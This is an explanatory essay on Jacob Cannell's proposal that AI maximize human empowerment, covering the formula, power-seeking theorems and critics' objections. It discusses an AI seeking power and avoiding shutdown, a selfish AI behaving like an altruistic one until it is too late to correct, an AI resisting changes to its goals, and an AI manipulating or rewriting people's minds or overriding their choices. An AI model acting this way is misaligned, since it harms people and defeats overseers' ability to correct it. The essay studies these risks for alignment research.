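# Jacob Cannell's proposal that AI should maximize human empowerment

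## What empowerment measures and what Cannell proposed

An AI system that plans and acts for itself needs a goal, and the choice of goal matters more as the system becomes more powerful. Human values are the obvious candidate, but nobody has written them down in a form that a machine could optimize. They also differ between people, conflict within one person and change over a lifetime. An AI could try to learn them from what people do and say, but it might learn them slightly wrong and then pursue the wrong version very effectively.

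In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience on the discussion site LessWrong, argued that a safe AI doesn't need a detailed model of our values: "It simply needs to empower us." Such an AI would try to keep as many futures as possible within people's reach and let them choose. The proposal relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will seek the same means, such as resources, knowledge and survival.

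"Empowerment" here is a technical term for a quantity with a formula that predates Cannell's post by seventeen years. Most of what is attractive or worrying about the proposal comes from what that formula measures.

### A measure of options, in bits

The formula comes from Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, three researchers at the University of Hertfordshire. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), they wanted to spare designers from having to invent a new utility function, a score for ranking situations, for every new task. They sought one score that would serve any agent anywhere. They noted that Othello players do well to keep many moves available when other things are equal, that a high-ranking chimpanzee has more choice of mates, and that a person with money can do more things. Their motto was "everything else being equal, keep your options open." Cannell quotes their companion paper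 from the same year, *Empowerment*, when introducing the idea.

They used communication theory to turn the motto into a number. A sender transmits a signal $X$ and a receiver gets a signal $Y$. The channel between them is the set of probabilities $p(y \mid x)$ of receiving $y$ when the sender transmits $x$. Mutual information, $I(X;Y)$, is how much you learn about the sent signal, on average, from the received one. Its unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers were equally likely.

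In a simple example, a light switch is the sender's signal and a lamp is what arrives. Somebody sets the switch by tossing a fair coin. If the lamp always follows the switch, it carries one bit about the switch. If it follows the switch nine times in ten, it carries about 0.53 bits, and if it flickers at random, it carries none. The amount also depends on how the sender behaves, since someone who never touches the switch sends no information however good the wiring is. Channel capacity is the highest mutual information over all ways of choosing what to send, so it doesn't depend on what a particular sender does.

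Klyubin and colleagues treat an agent's actions as the sent signal and the agent's later sensor reading as the received one. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

$$\mathcal{E} \;=\; \max_{p(a)} I(A;S) \;=\; \max_{p(a)} \sum_{a,s} p(s \mid a)\,p(a)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s \mid a)}{\sum_{a'} p(s \mid a')\,p(a')}$$

Here $A$ is a sequence of $n$ actions, $S$ is the reading after the last action, and the maximum is taken over every way of choosing sequences, including random ones. Empowerment is therefore the most information an agent's possible actions can transmit to that later reading. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same reading has zero bits of empowerment. An agent that can reliably force the world into either of two distinguishable conditions has one bit. Because of the maximum, empowerment measures what the agent could do rather than what it does, so a miser and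 a spender with equal fortunes start out with equal scores.

In a deterministic environment, empowerment is $\log_2$ of the number of states the agent can reach in $n$ steps. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) gives a short proof, adapted from Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013). Mutual information is the uncertainty about the outcome minus the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known, $I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$. The actions determine the outcome, so the second term is zero. The first term is at most the logarithm of the number of reachable states. The agent attains this maximum by picking one action sequence for each reachable state and choosing among those sequences with equal probability.

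In a simple example, a person stands on a five-by-five grid of cells and at each step can move north, south, east or west, or stay put. Walking into the outer wall leaves the person in place.

| Steps ahead | Cells reachable from the centre | Bits | Cells reachable from a corner | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.32 | 3 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 13 | 3.70 | 6 | 2.58 |
| 3 | 21 | 4.39 | 10 | 3.32 |
| 4 | 25 | 4.64 | 15 | 3.91 |
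| 8 | 25 | 4.64 | 25 | 4.64 |

The first two figures for the centre match the formula that Klyubin and colleagues give for an endless grid, $2n^2 + 2n + 1$ cells after $n$ steps. From the third step, the walls reduce the number of cells the person can reach. By the eighth step, the person can reach as many cells from the corner as from the centre, so the starting position no longer affects the count. The measure therefore depends on the planning horizon, meaning how far ahead an agent looks when it compares actions, and somebody has to choose that horizon.

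A person locked in a single cell can reach only one state, so their empowerment is $\log_2 1 = 0$. Klyubin and colleagues suggest assuming that all of a dead agent's actions have the same effect, which makes its empowerment zero too. Because of the logarithm, each new option adds less empowerment the more options a person already has. Opening a second cell to the prisoner adds one bit, while opening a twenty-sixth to someone who can already reach 25 adds about 0.06 bits.

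Nothing in the formula refers to what the person wants. Suppose the person stands at the centre, looks four steps ahead and needs medicine that lies in one corner. Walling off that corner leaves 24 reachable cells, or 4.58 bits, and so does walling off an empty corner. Klyubin and colleagues see this as the main advantage of using information theory, because the measure then doesn't depend on a task or on the "meaning" of any state. Cannell also sees it as a strength, and points out in the comments under the post that one can compute empowerment for an agent with no clear utility function, or even for an output channel that no agent controls.

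### Observations or states

The original definition of empowerment includes only effects that the agent can sense, as an experiment in the 2005 paper shows. Klyubin and colleagues placed a box on their endless grid and calculated empowerment over five steps. An agent with no box nearby had $\log_2 61$, or 5.93 bits. An immovable box lowered the figure in its neighbourhood, to as little as 5.86, because it blocked some paths. A box that the agent could push raised it, to as much as 7.79, because the agent could determine the box's final position as well as its own. When the sensor reading left out the pushable box, the figure was 5.93 everywhere. Salge and colleagues therefore describe empowerment as a measure of both control and the ability to sense it.

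Cannell objects to the opposite error, counting perceived control that amounts to very little. In a world made of text, an agent would come close to maximizing the score with a command that echoes back whatever it types. Ten freely chosen letters carry 47 bits from keyboard to screen, more than ten times what the person at the centre of the floor gets from two steps of walking, but they change nothing except the screen. A mirror does the same for a body in three dimensions. Cannell therefore prefers to measure the channel from actions to future states of the world, as predicted by the AI's world model (its learned internal picture of how the world works, including the people in it). Immediate sensor inputs affect only part of that picture, so an agent gains much less by wiring its output to its own input. The choice matters in practice for an AI that serves people, because it is easy to give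 someone control over their own screen.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) also takes states as the target, and it changes the 2005 formula in two further ways. It lets each action depend on everything that has happened so far, instead of fixing the whole action sequence in advance, and it counts distinguishable trajectories instead of endpoints. An agent taking two steps from the centre of the floor has 25 such trajectories, or 4.64 bits, compared with 13 endpoints, or 3.70 bits. The paper also computes a human's empowerment given how a nearby robot behaves, averaging over the robot's actions. An assistant needs a measure like this because its own behaviour affects the person's empowerment.

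Moving the target to states leaves a harder problem at the other end of the channel, with the agent's actions. The formula treats the agent as a black box outside the world that can always emit any sequence of actions. Real agents are physical, so somebody can unplug them, and they are limited in what they can work out. Cannell observes that some fairly short string of keystrokes, typed into an internet-connected computer now, would give the typist control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. A naive calculation would count that fortune as within reach of anyone with such a computer, even someone who couldn't work out what to type. Cannell suggests counting only the states an agent could plausibly reach, given a realistic model of its computing power. Exact capacity is infeasible to compute over long horizons anyway, so any working system would use an approximation.

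Cannell does not think these problems matter much for safety, because every powerful AI will have to solve them for its own purposes. That seems hasty. To pursue its own power, an AI needs a realistic estimate of what it can work out, but being able to make that estimate does not by itself tell it what humans can work out, which it would need to know to empower them.

### The selfish and the altruistic agent

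Cannell sketches two designs that share almost all their machinery. The selfish one works as follows.

1. It begins with a poor world model and acts at random, or on simpler mechanisms such as habits learned from human data.
2. After a great deal of training, the world model can predict a range of long-term futures. Each predicted state contains representations of agents, the AI itself among them.
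3. The AI finds itself in those futures and passes its own state to an empowerment estimator, a module that returns an approximate score.
4. That score is the main input to its utility function, and the AI plans so as to make it high.

The altruistic agent differs only at the third step, where it finds the *other* agents in the predicted futures and passes their states to the estimator. Suppose each agent is on the five-by-five floor, beside a locked cell with a person in it. The selfish agent has no reason to fetch the key unless the door blocks its own path. For the altruistic agent, opening the door is worth up to 4.70 bits if the horizon is long enough to cover the floor, because the person could then reach 26 cells instead of one.

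Because the two designs differ so little, Cannell concludes that alignment may be easier than many people expected, though it will not happen automatically. Their similarity also means that progress towards one is progress towards the other.

Cannell's earlier post, *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), describes how an AI would come to have the altruistic version of step three. LOVE stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment", and a simbox is a closed simulated world in which developers can test agents that do not know they are in a simulation. Comments on LessWrong were linking to the post by 29 September 2022, and the empowerment post followed on 23 October. In the earlier post, agents start out selfish, because something has to drive their learning before they understand anyone else, and become altruistic as their models of others improve. Cannell warns that switching too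 early could stunt the agent's learning, while switching too late could leave a powerful selfish agent.

To make the switch, developers also have to locate what the AI has learned about other people, which could be anywhere among billions of artificial neurons, and they cannot know the place in advance. Cannell suggests "correlation-guided proxy matching", which means building in a crude detector whose activity correlates with the learned representation and using the correlation to find that representation. Cannell thinks babies may do something similar, starting with a detector for little more than a smiley face and eventually recognizing actual faces. In a comment under the October post, Cannell calls this a "current best vague guess" about how brains solve the problem. *Blog post review* (2022), a mostly sympathetic assessment of the LOVE post on the blog Bayesian Investor, doubts that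 an AI's utility function will be easy to modify in this way and expects the AI to resist if developers wait too long. The two designs are similar in theory, but nobody has shown that a developer could simply redirect one into the other.

In the LOVE post, agents might optimize for other people's values or for their empowerment. The post suggests, mostly in footnotes, that optimizing for empowerment could let an AI avoid modelling values in detail. The October post makes that suggestion its main thesis. Cannell doesn't claim to have been the first to propose it. Tim Franzmeyer, Mateusz Malinowski and João Henriques had already published a version in 2021 and tested it in small simulated worlds. Cannell reports reaching the idea independently and finding their paper only during the final editing of the LOVE post.

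### Why "almost"

The title includes the word "almost" because Cannell concedes that empowerment doesn't cover everything people want. Someone who spends a few hundred dollars on a splendid dinner has fewer options the next morning, so an agent that cared only about that person's empowerment would always advise against the dinner. Cannell accepts this in the comments and claims only that empowerment approximates the long-term part of what people want, beyond some reasonable cutoff. For the short-term part, the AI should learn human values directly. Cannell writes that this "is why the title is now" what it is, which suggests that "almost" was added later.

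So the proposal still needs value learning, but for a smaller task. Cannell expects this task to be far easier than predicting what people will want in the distant future, where errors compound and the values themselves may change, but admits to not having investigated it much in the post. The post gives no worked-out rule for combining the two parts or for setting the cutoff between them. Cannell raises the possibility of tuning the AI's discount factor, the number between 0 and 1 by which value is multiplied for each step of delay, to match the one people use, so that the AI would trade some of a person's long-term options for nearer ones. Cannell adds that doing this too much would weaken the fit between empowerment and people's goals, which the proposal depends on.

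## Why Cannell thinks empowerment can stand in for human values

Cannell's case for the altruistic agent begins with four statements. According to *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, at least one of them must be true:

1. In realistic environments, agents with different goals do not converge on seeking empowerment.
2. Approximate empowerment is useless as a built-in motivation for general AI, meaning AI with roughly the range of a human mind.
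3. General AI will not learn models of itself and others.
4. The altruistic and selfish agents differ only in whose empowerment they maximize.

If agents converge on empowerment, if a rough measure of it helps in building general AI, and if such AI will model itself and others, then altruistic and selfish agents differ only in whose empowerment they maximize.

Cannell accepts all three conditions. Convergence seems "intuitively obvious" to Cannell, and if it were false, AI systems would have less reason to seize power, which would also be good for safety. To support usefulness, Cannell points to experiments in which software agents driven only by approximate empowerment moved to the middle of mazes, used keys, escaped predators and learned to walk. Cannell also thinks an AI in a world full of people would struggle to plan without a model of them and of itself.

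One commenter asked why all four statements couldn't be false, and nothing in the logic rules that out. The three conditions concern what is useful to an AI and what it will know, while the conclusion concerns what its developers can make it want. If pointing a goal at a human is much harder than pointing it at the AI itself, all three conditions could hold and the selfish agent would still be far easier to build. The conclusion can also be read as true by definition, since that is how Cannell defines the two agents. But then the three conditions add nothing, and a developer can't learn from the conclusion how hard it is to point a goal at a human.

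Cannell relies on convergence a second time to argue that the altruistic design would do people good, since this doesn't follow even if the two designs are close.

### Power now, value later

Cannell gives the central claim as a formula in the comments. Let $w_t$ be the state of the world at step $t$, $V$ the value a person places on that state, $P$ the person's power in it and $\beta$ the discount factor. A planner $f$ takes a sum to maximize and returns the best plan. Then, as $\beta$ approaches 1,

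$$f\left(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\beta^t P(w_t)\right) \;\approx\; f\left(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\beta^t V(w_t)\right)$$

Cannell argues that if the distant future counts almost as much as the present, the plan that gives a person the most power over time is nearly the same as the plan that gives them the most of what they value, whatever that is. He claims this holds for "a wide class of value functions" and accepts that it fails for some, such as those of a person who wants to die.

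Cannell's argument depends on our uncertainty about what people will want in the distant future. He argues that an AI that handles this uncertainty correctly will spread its guesses about future goals as evenly as it can, and that maximizing empowerment amounts to serving that whole range of goals.

An example shows why this is plausible. Suppose a person's goal is one of 16 outcomes and the AI has no idea which. It can put the person in position A, which leaves 8 of the outcomes within reach (3 bits), or in position B, which leaves 2 (1 bit). The person can reach the goal with probability 8/16 from A and 2/16 from B, so the AI should choose A even though it doesn't know the goal.

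If the AI learns that the goal is one of B's two outcomes, and A's eight include neither, position A still has its 3 bits but is no use to the person. Even without certainty, B becomes the better choice once the chance that the goal is among its two outcomes passes 4/11, or about 36 percent, assuming the other 14 outcomes remain equally likely. A friend of the person could easily be that confident. So the argument is strongest for goals that nobody can foresee, and it weakens as the AI learns more about the person.

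The formula is also stronger than the example supports. Suppose A's eight outcomes are rooms behind one-way doors. A plan that maximizes the sum of future power keeps the person outside forever, because going through any door cuts the options to one, whereas a plan that maximizes the sum of future value sends the person through the right door at once. The two plans still differ as $\beta$ approaches 1.

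Cannell later gave a more careful version in notes added to *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), a friendly critique by Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and on how the brain produces motivation. In this version, power at one time converges to value at a later time, given a long enough gap. This is plausible, because somebody standing in front of eight doors on Monday is well placed to get what they want on Tuesday. But power is then valuable only because it can be used later, and a plan that maximizes power at every step never uses it.

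### What the theorems establish

Cannell's comment attributes the formula to "convergence to empowerment theorems" without naming any. The leading theorems of this kind come from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, each of which pays some reward. They define its power in a state as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible assignments of reward:

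$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) \;=\; \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most total discounted reward the agent can get from state $s$ under reward function $R$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ is the average over reward functions. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

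Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can choose the better of two states and stay there has 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. In the 16-outcome example, B would also have 2/3 and A would have 8/9, so A is higher than B on both this measure and empowerment.

The theorems require a symmetry in the environment, meaning that relabelling some states turns the smaller of two sets of options into part of the larger. Turner and colleagues consider every way of shuffling any given assignment of rewards among the states. They prove that the state with the larger set of options has more power under at least as many of these shuffles as the state with the smaller set. They also prove that if an agent must choose between two branches, each leading to states it can reach in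 no other way, the larger branch is the best choice under at least as many shuffles as the smaller one. A shut-down agent has only one state left to it, so most reward assignments give a very patient agent a reason to avoid shutdown.

This is much weaker than what Cannell needs. Agents with different goals may all take the larger branch at a fork and then follow different paths, whereas Cannell writes of plans collapsing onto a "convergent golden path". The move towards more power also isn't always the best one. In one of Turner and colleagues' environments, going north leads to a power of 3/4 and going north-east to 2/3, yet north is the best move for only a third of random rewards, because it is a detour for most goals. They also assume that the agent sees everything relevant and plans perfectly, and they caution that they have not proved that superintelligent AI will seek power.

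Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes less about what agents want and finds a limit that applies directly to empowerment. For some pairs of positions, which one an agent would prefer depends on what kind of goals it has. The proof works for any number of outcomes above two, and this example again uses 16. In one position, a person can rule out any single outcome, and the other 15 are then equally likely. In the other, a person can favour any single outcome, which then has a 3 in 18 chance, while each of the rest has a 1 in 18 chance.

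| | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success for someone happy with every outcome but one | 100% | 94% |
| Chance of success for someone happy with only one outcome | 7% | 17% |
| Empowerment | 0.093 bits | 0.094 bits |

Someone who is easy to please should want to rule out the one bad outcome, while someone who is hard to please should want to favour the one good outcome. Empowerment gives the two positions almost the same score, and the slight difference favours the wrong one for the person who is easy to please. Because empowerment scores every position, it ranks every pair, and Tarsney proves that no ranking of every pair can predict the likelier choice for all the ways in which goals might vary.

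Other results in the same paper support Cannell's proposal. A position that offers everything another does, and more, is at least as good for any goal. Most agents would also want nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, unless they already expected to do very well or would have to give up a great deal to get it. An AI that could give people that much power would not have to deal with the less clear cases in between.

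Tarsney also quotes the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who doubts that power is a convergent goal. Gallow warns that if "power" just means being able to pursue your ends effectively and without sacrifice, then it is useful by definition, and calling it a convergent goal is uninteresting. This objection doesn't apply to empowerment, whose definition doesn't mention ends.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that power would help with most goals from the claim that agents will therefore pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because other people and the rule of law matter too. This is a serious objection to predictions of an AI takeover, but it does little to weaken Cannell's use of power as a proxy, which requires only the first claim.

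Another of Thorstad's objections does apply to it. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave. The theorems then favour entering Dreamland because it offers more states, even if all the agent can do there is count sheep. The same problem arises when an AI maximizes a person's empowerment. Over a long enough horizon, a sealed building with a thousand identical empty rooms gives them 9.97 bits of empowerment, more than twice as much as the open five-by-five floor, but nobody would want an AI to move them there. An AI could avoid this mistake by counting only the differences that matter to people, but then it would have to know something about what matters to them.

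All these results concern an agent that gains power and then uses it for its own goal. Cannell's AI gains power for someone else, who has to choose well among the options, and people often don't. Also, a selfish agent with some further goal gives up power when doing so serves that goal, whereas Cannell's AI would have the person's power as its final goal.

Still, the theorems offer some support. Suppose an AI doesn't know a person's goal but trusts the person to pursue it well. It should then maximize the person's expected success, averaged over all the goals they might have, which is essentially the quantity Turner and colleagues call power. The average changes as the AI learns about the goal, and once the AI is sure of the goal, the average is just the person's expected success at achieving it. This makes power a sensible starting point for an AI that goes on to learn what people want,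 but it doesn't justify using power in place of that learning.

### Finding the human in the model

The selfish and altruistic agents differ in practice, despite the claim that their designs are nearly the same. A selfish agent produces its own actions and can continually check their effects. An altruistic agent has to identify a person in its learned world model and work out which events count as that person's actions, and its developers have to make its goal refer only to that person.

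Cannell replies in the empowerment post that a selfish agent faces much the same problem. It has to recognize itself in predicted futures, even after it has changed, and it has to do so by its physical influence on the world because a fixed location in its own memory won't work. Cannell adds that a mind learns most of what it knows about minds from itself, so it can use its self-model as a template for modelling others, much as a chess player predicts an opponent's move by asking what they would play in the same position.

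This only partly closes the gap. A selfish agent that overestimates its own abilities can learn when its plans fail, but an altruistic agent that overestimates a human's abilities may keep scoring its plans well while the human is stuck. Using itself as the template makes this error more likely, since a superhuman AI would tend to assume people have abilities like its own. Cannell mentions the human version of this mistake, the false consensus effect, in which people assume that others think as they do.

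In the comments under Cannell's post, Byrnes also questions what the AI would take "empowerment" to mean. He asks how somebody would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle, and says he has no idea. The everyday concept breaks down in unusual cases, and the far future will have many of them. Cannell answers that the AI would not rely on the everyday concept, because developers would make a measure of empowerment its core utility function. That helps in Byrnes's example, provided that the function actually measures the turtle's empowerment.

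Byrnes doubts that training would give an AI exactly the intended goal. The AI would pursue some goal Y that was not identical to empowerment, so developers should ask whether they want Y. Human kindness can miss its target in a similar way, because someone who finds it painful to think of another person as helpless can relieve the pain by helping, but also by not thinking about that person or no longer counting them as someone who matters. This objection applies to any goal developers might try to train into an AI, including human values, so it gives no reason to prefer a rival proposal. But it does mean that developers could learn little about their actual AI from a theorem about empowerment, unless Y was very close to empowerment.

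Cannell argues that a selfish AI would also have to solve the problems of measuring empowerment, and he means this reply to cover nearly all technical objections. It is a fair answer to many doubts about feasibility, but not to the worry about misjudging humans, and it doesn't address whether the result would be good. For example, an AI that kept people alive, rich and permanently frustrated would have failed as a helper, even though a selfish AI with the same effect on people might be working perfectly.

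### The argument from evolution

Empowerment might still suit humans in particular because of how their values evolved. Evolution selects for reproduction, which Cannell places about $10^{11}$ neural clock cycles after birth (100 cycles a second for some 32 years). A brain that runs on 20 watts can't plan that far ahead in detail, so it needs nearer goals, and Cannell thinks the main one that evolved is empowerment. In his view, curiosity improves prediction and therefore control, status brings influence over other people, and video games are fun because the player's power grows quickly. He makes exceptions for sexual attraction and for love of family and allies. If this is right, an AI that empowered people would also serve most of their other values.

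Byrnes replies that people want fun, status and the rest for their own sake. Evolution may have built in a desire for status because status tended to bring power, but that doesn't mean people are really after power. Infants can't calculate which actions will empower them, and adults often gain power without meaning to. For example, people may learn not to cross a hot-tempered neighbour, but the neighbour doesn't lose their temper for that reason. Cannell had mostly agreed in an earlier exchange, but in the notes on Byrnes's post he denies that the drive for status is innate. On that view, infants try to control whatever affects their surroundings, which turns out to include their parents' beliefs, and the pursuit of status develops from those attempts at control.

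The dispute matters less to the proposal than it might seem. Even if Cannell is right that a love of discovery grows out of an infant's drive for control, an adult may still love discovery for itself, and would lose something if an AI found a route to greater control that left nothing to discover. Reproduction is an even clearer case. Cannell himself holds that evolution shaped human drives around leaving descendants, but he does not conclude that an AI should maximize the number of anyone's descendants.

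Cannell states that empowerment and related measures explain people's behaviour in games better than the games' own scores do. He cites Brendon Matusch, Jimmy Ba and Danijar Hafner (2020) but gives no figures. Even a close match would be limited evidence that people's choices follow empowerment outside games. Finding out what you can do is a large part of the appeal of many games, and choices in a game don't require players to consider their children or debts.

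### Alike at first

Cannell concedes that, because of convergence, even an altruistic AI would begin by gathering power for itself. It needs knowledge, money and computing power before it can do much for anybody, and it can't help people once it has been switched off. Cannell points out that even two agents with the same final goal would each start this way, because each has its own view of the world and its own actions. The plans of an altruistic and a selfish AI would therefore look very similar at first and diverge only later, at a time that depends on their discount factors and planning horizons. Cannell calls this "probably bad news for alignment", since it would be very hard to tell from an AI's words or actions which kind it was.

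Cannell hopes that developers could tell an altruistic AI from a selfish one by examining its internal workings, or by testing it in simulated worlds where the two would start to behave differently sooner. In the real world, one likely point of divergence is uploading, the copying of human minds into computers. Cannell expects a truly altruistic AI to support uploading and help the uploaded minds grow, and a selfish one not to, whatever it had said before. By then it might be too late to correct a selfish AI. Cannell's formula makes this problem worse because it requires a discount factor close to 1, which means the AI gives a lot of weight to the distant future. The more weight it gives, the better power works as a stand-in for distant goals, but the longer a selfish AI has reason to behave like an altruistic one.

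## Whether a person's own wishes would survive

Even if developers built the altruistic agent and it really aimed to empower one person, it could get in that person's way, because people also want to use their power, give some of it up and remain who they are. Readers of Cannell's post raised several such cases, and he answered most of them.

### Keeping power or using it

If a person has three coins and can later use each in one of two ways, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible outcomes, or 3 bits of empowerment. If they spend one coin today on something they enjoy, 4 outcomes remain, or 2 bits. An AI that scores only empowerment counts the purchase as a loss, however much the person enjoys it.

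Byrnes makes the general version of this objection in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*. People gather power as a means to what they ultimately want, and his examples include truth, friendship and kittens. An AI that maximizes their power will help them gather it but oppose them when they "cash in", and it would prefer that they had no wish to. Byrnes explains that the AI wants people to have power *later*. Somebody with full power now can choose to have less later, for example by spending their savings, so an AI that always wants people to have power later never wants them to have it now.

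Cannell replies with an example in which uploading becomes feasible in 2048 and developers have built the AI to maximize how empowered humans are in that year. How people use their power in 2049 would then make no difference to the AI's goal. Byrnes grants that an AI with this stable goal would not have the problem.

With a fixed date, however, the AI would still count every spent coin as a loss until 2048, and somebody would have to choose the year in advance. Cannell therefore suggests a continuous schedule instead, in which the AI learns people's discount factor and their short-term wants.

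Checking on a schedule brings the problem back. Suppose the AI checks the person's coins on three mornings. Keeping all three coins scores 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, while spending one each afternoon scores 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. The two plans tie, at 3 each, only if the discount factor is zero, so that the AI ignores every morning after the first. At any higher discount factor, hoarding scores more. At 0.5, it scores 5.25 and spending scores 4.25.

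To avoid hoarding, Cannell's AI must learn a person's short-term wants well enough to know that they would enjoy today's purchase, and it must rate that enjoyment above the options lost by buying. Byrnes suspects that if developers found a good enough account of people's other wants, the empowerment part would become unnecessary or even harmful. An AI that aimed at human flourishing could work out that people need power to flourish. Byrnes has the stronger argument, because Cannell's design avoids hoarding only to the extent that it relies on values the AI has learned.

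### Committing to a choice

Some people give up options on purpose. Stephen Zhao, a commenter who decided against a research project on human empowerment partly for this reason, gives the examples of tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and environmentalists who volunteer to be tied to a tree in protest. They want to commit to a decision and accept its consequences, and an AI that kept all their options open would stop them.

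Cannell answers that in most such cases people trade one kind of power for another. The tourists give up money but gain knowledge and a great story, which helps them socially. He counts only a few pleasures, such as an expensive meal eaten alone, as pure losses. That is a fair description of many purchases, but it makes the AI's support for a choice depend on the side benefits. The AI would give less support to a tourist who wanted to see the deep ocean but never planned to tell anyone about it, or to a protester who expected to lose.

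Zhao also cites *AvE* (2020), in which Du, Tiomkin and colleagues trained assistants to increase a person's empowerment without telling the assistants the person's goal. Their first test, on a simulated grid, shows why this is attractive. Heavy blocks trapped a person who was trying to reach a goal, and the assistant could move the blocks. With a block on each of the person's four sides, an assistant that inferred the goal from the person's movements always succeeded if it had only two candidate goals and one was right. It succeeded in 55 percent of trials if the true goal was missing from its list, and in 50 percent if every cell was a candidate. It failed when it moved a block onto the goal, because the person then waited beside the block and gave no further clues. An assistant that maximized empowerment succeeded every time, though the person needed 4.8 steps on average instead of 2.57.

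The second test used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot program could override the player's inputs but wasn't given the flags' location. Du and colleagues rewarded one version of the copilot only for successful landings and the other for empowerment as well, which they estimated by simulating ten random flights from the craft's current state and measuring how widely the final positions varied. Twenty people practised for 25 rounds and then played 50 rounds with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed. Players could improve over time, so the team balanced the order in which they used the copilots.

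People landed successfully in 17 percent of rounds with the ordinary copilot and in 33 percent with the empowering one (p < 0.0001). The empowering copilot kept the craft slower and steadier, which made it easier to steer. People also rated their control higher with it, at 4.7 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale, but this difference was not significant after the team corrected for the number of questions. When the empowerment bonus had too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered instead of landing, because landing would take away the craft's ability to go almost anywhere.

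Cannell is not surprised that some settings fail, and blames the shortness of the game. If fuel were limited, a crash meant death and the pilot had years of work to do after landing, a safe landing would also be the best plan for empowerment. Zhao replies that the result still shows empowerment is "not a safe target for optimization". Zhao is also not convinced that looking further ahead would solve the problem, because the AI hovers if the horizon is too short, never lets people spend anything if it is too long, and will behave oddly around any fixed cutoff.

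Cannell is probably right about the spacecraft. But Du and colleagues chose the weight by trying values from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots and keeping the one that performed best, 0.001. They could judge performance because they knew the pilots wanted to land. Setting the same weight for a person's whole life would require knowing a good deal about what that person wanted, and the proposal was supposed to make such knowledge unnecessary.

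### Changing what the person wants

An AI that foresees people spending their power could also try to change their minds. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, compares a person's values to water running downhill. As people change themselves in the direction they currently prefer, the slope shifts and they may come to want something slightly different. Some water settles in a nearby pond, but some joins a river and reaches the ocean. Steiner worries that too many rivers end there: "Being in the ocean means forgetting where you started." An AI that aimed to make people powerful would prefer them to want power for its own sake, so a kind person, a sadist and a paperclip-making machine would all end up the same.

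Cannell thinks that the future branches and that the path to power is different for each person. He also says that an AI aiming at somebody's long-term empowerment has no reason to change their long-term goals, though it may want them to be more patient.

At any single moment, a miser and an equally rich spender have the same empowerment. But the spender will have less money later, so an AI that also values people's future empowerment has a reason to turn the spender into a miser.

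Byrnes raises almost exactly this case in the comments under *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. The AI could spend Monday gathering resources and hand them to the person on Tuesday. Or it could spend Monday brainwashing the person to be hungrier for power, so that the person may also gather more from Tuesday onwards. Byrnes considers the first good and the second bad, but can't see how the formula would distinguish between them. Cannell answers that an AI more capable than any human would do better to create the wealth itself than to turn the person into someone who could.

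The AI could both give a person more resources and talk them out of using them. Suppose someone has three coins and would spend two by Tuesday. If the AI adds a coin, the person has two left. If it also talks them out of spending, they have four. In his post, Cannell describes using clever words to steer people towards greater empowerment as "fairly low hanging fruit". He also predicts that the AI would eventually want to alter human minds, once they became the main limit on human power. He expects such changes to be in people's long-term interest, but concedes that they might remove some, though not most, human values.

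Cannell's other defence is that the AI has to find the same person in each predicted future to calculate their empowerment over time, so a plan that replaced them with somebody else would score nothing. Steiner calls this the most serious counterargument but doubts that it is enough, because the AI would still be free to change anything about the person that its test for identity didn't protect. It would look for the most powerful being that just passed that test.

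Byrnes uses friendship as an example of something people value that maximizing empowerment might not protect. He imagines that a system of automatically enforced contracts coordinates people better than trust does. An AI could introduce it and remove people's feelings of trust and friendship, which might leave them more empowered, but he would still consider that a terrible outcome. Cannell replies that the AI would value friendship directly as one of people's short-term wants, and that it would use a conservative model of humanity that rules out large changes. He adds that any successful scheme needs such a model, since an AI could otherwise satisfy "our" values by turning us into copies of itself.

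It is reasonable to demand that any proposal preserve a person's identity, but this is harder for Cannell's. A test of identity protects friendship only if it counts friendship as part of who someone is. The same goes for humour, laziness, religious faith and whatever else a person would hate to lose. A test that covers all of these would contain much of the detailed model of human values that Cannell hoped to avoid.

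Cannell also argues that competition for resources would push uploaded minds towards power-seeking values anyway, so an AI that empowered them would only be going along with that pressure. If so, people might well want an AI that helped them resist it.

### A wish to die

The commenter JenniferRM imagines a person who lives for another 500 years, climbing mountains, proving theorems and skiing on the moons of Saturn, then no longer consents to be in this world and wants to end their life, perhaps with a ceremony. JenniferRM asks what the AI would do, since a dead person has no empowerment.

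Cannell accepts that an AI devoted solely to this person's empowerment would never want them to give up. He says that by then the person might be too powerful for the AI's wishes to matter. An AI that served all of humanity might also tolerate some suicides, because they would barely reduce humanity's total empowerment. JenniferRM is not satisfied by the prospect of having to overpower or negotiate with the AI. The tolerance Cannell describes also differs from respect for a person's choice, because it depends on their share of the total being small.

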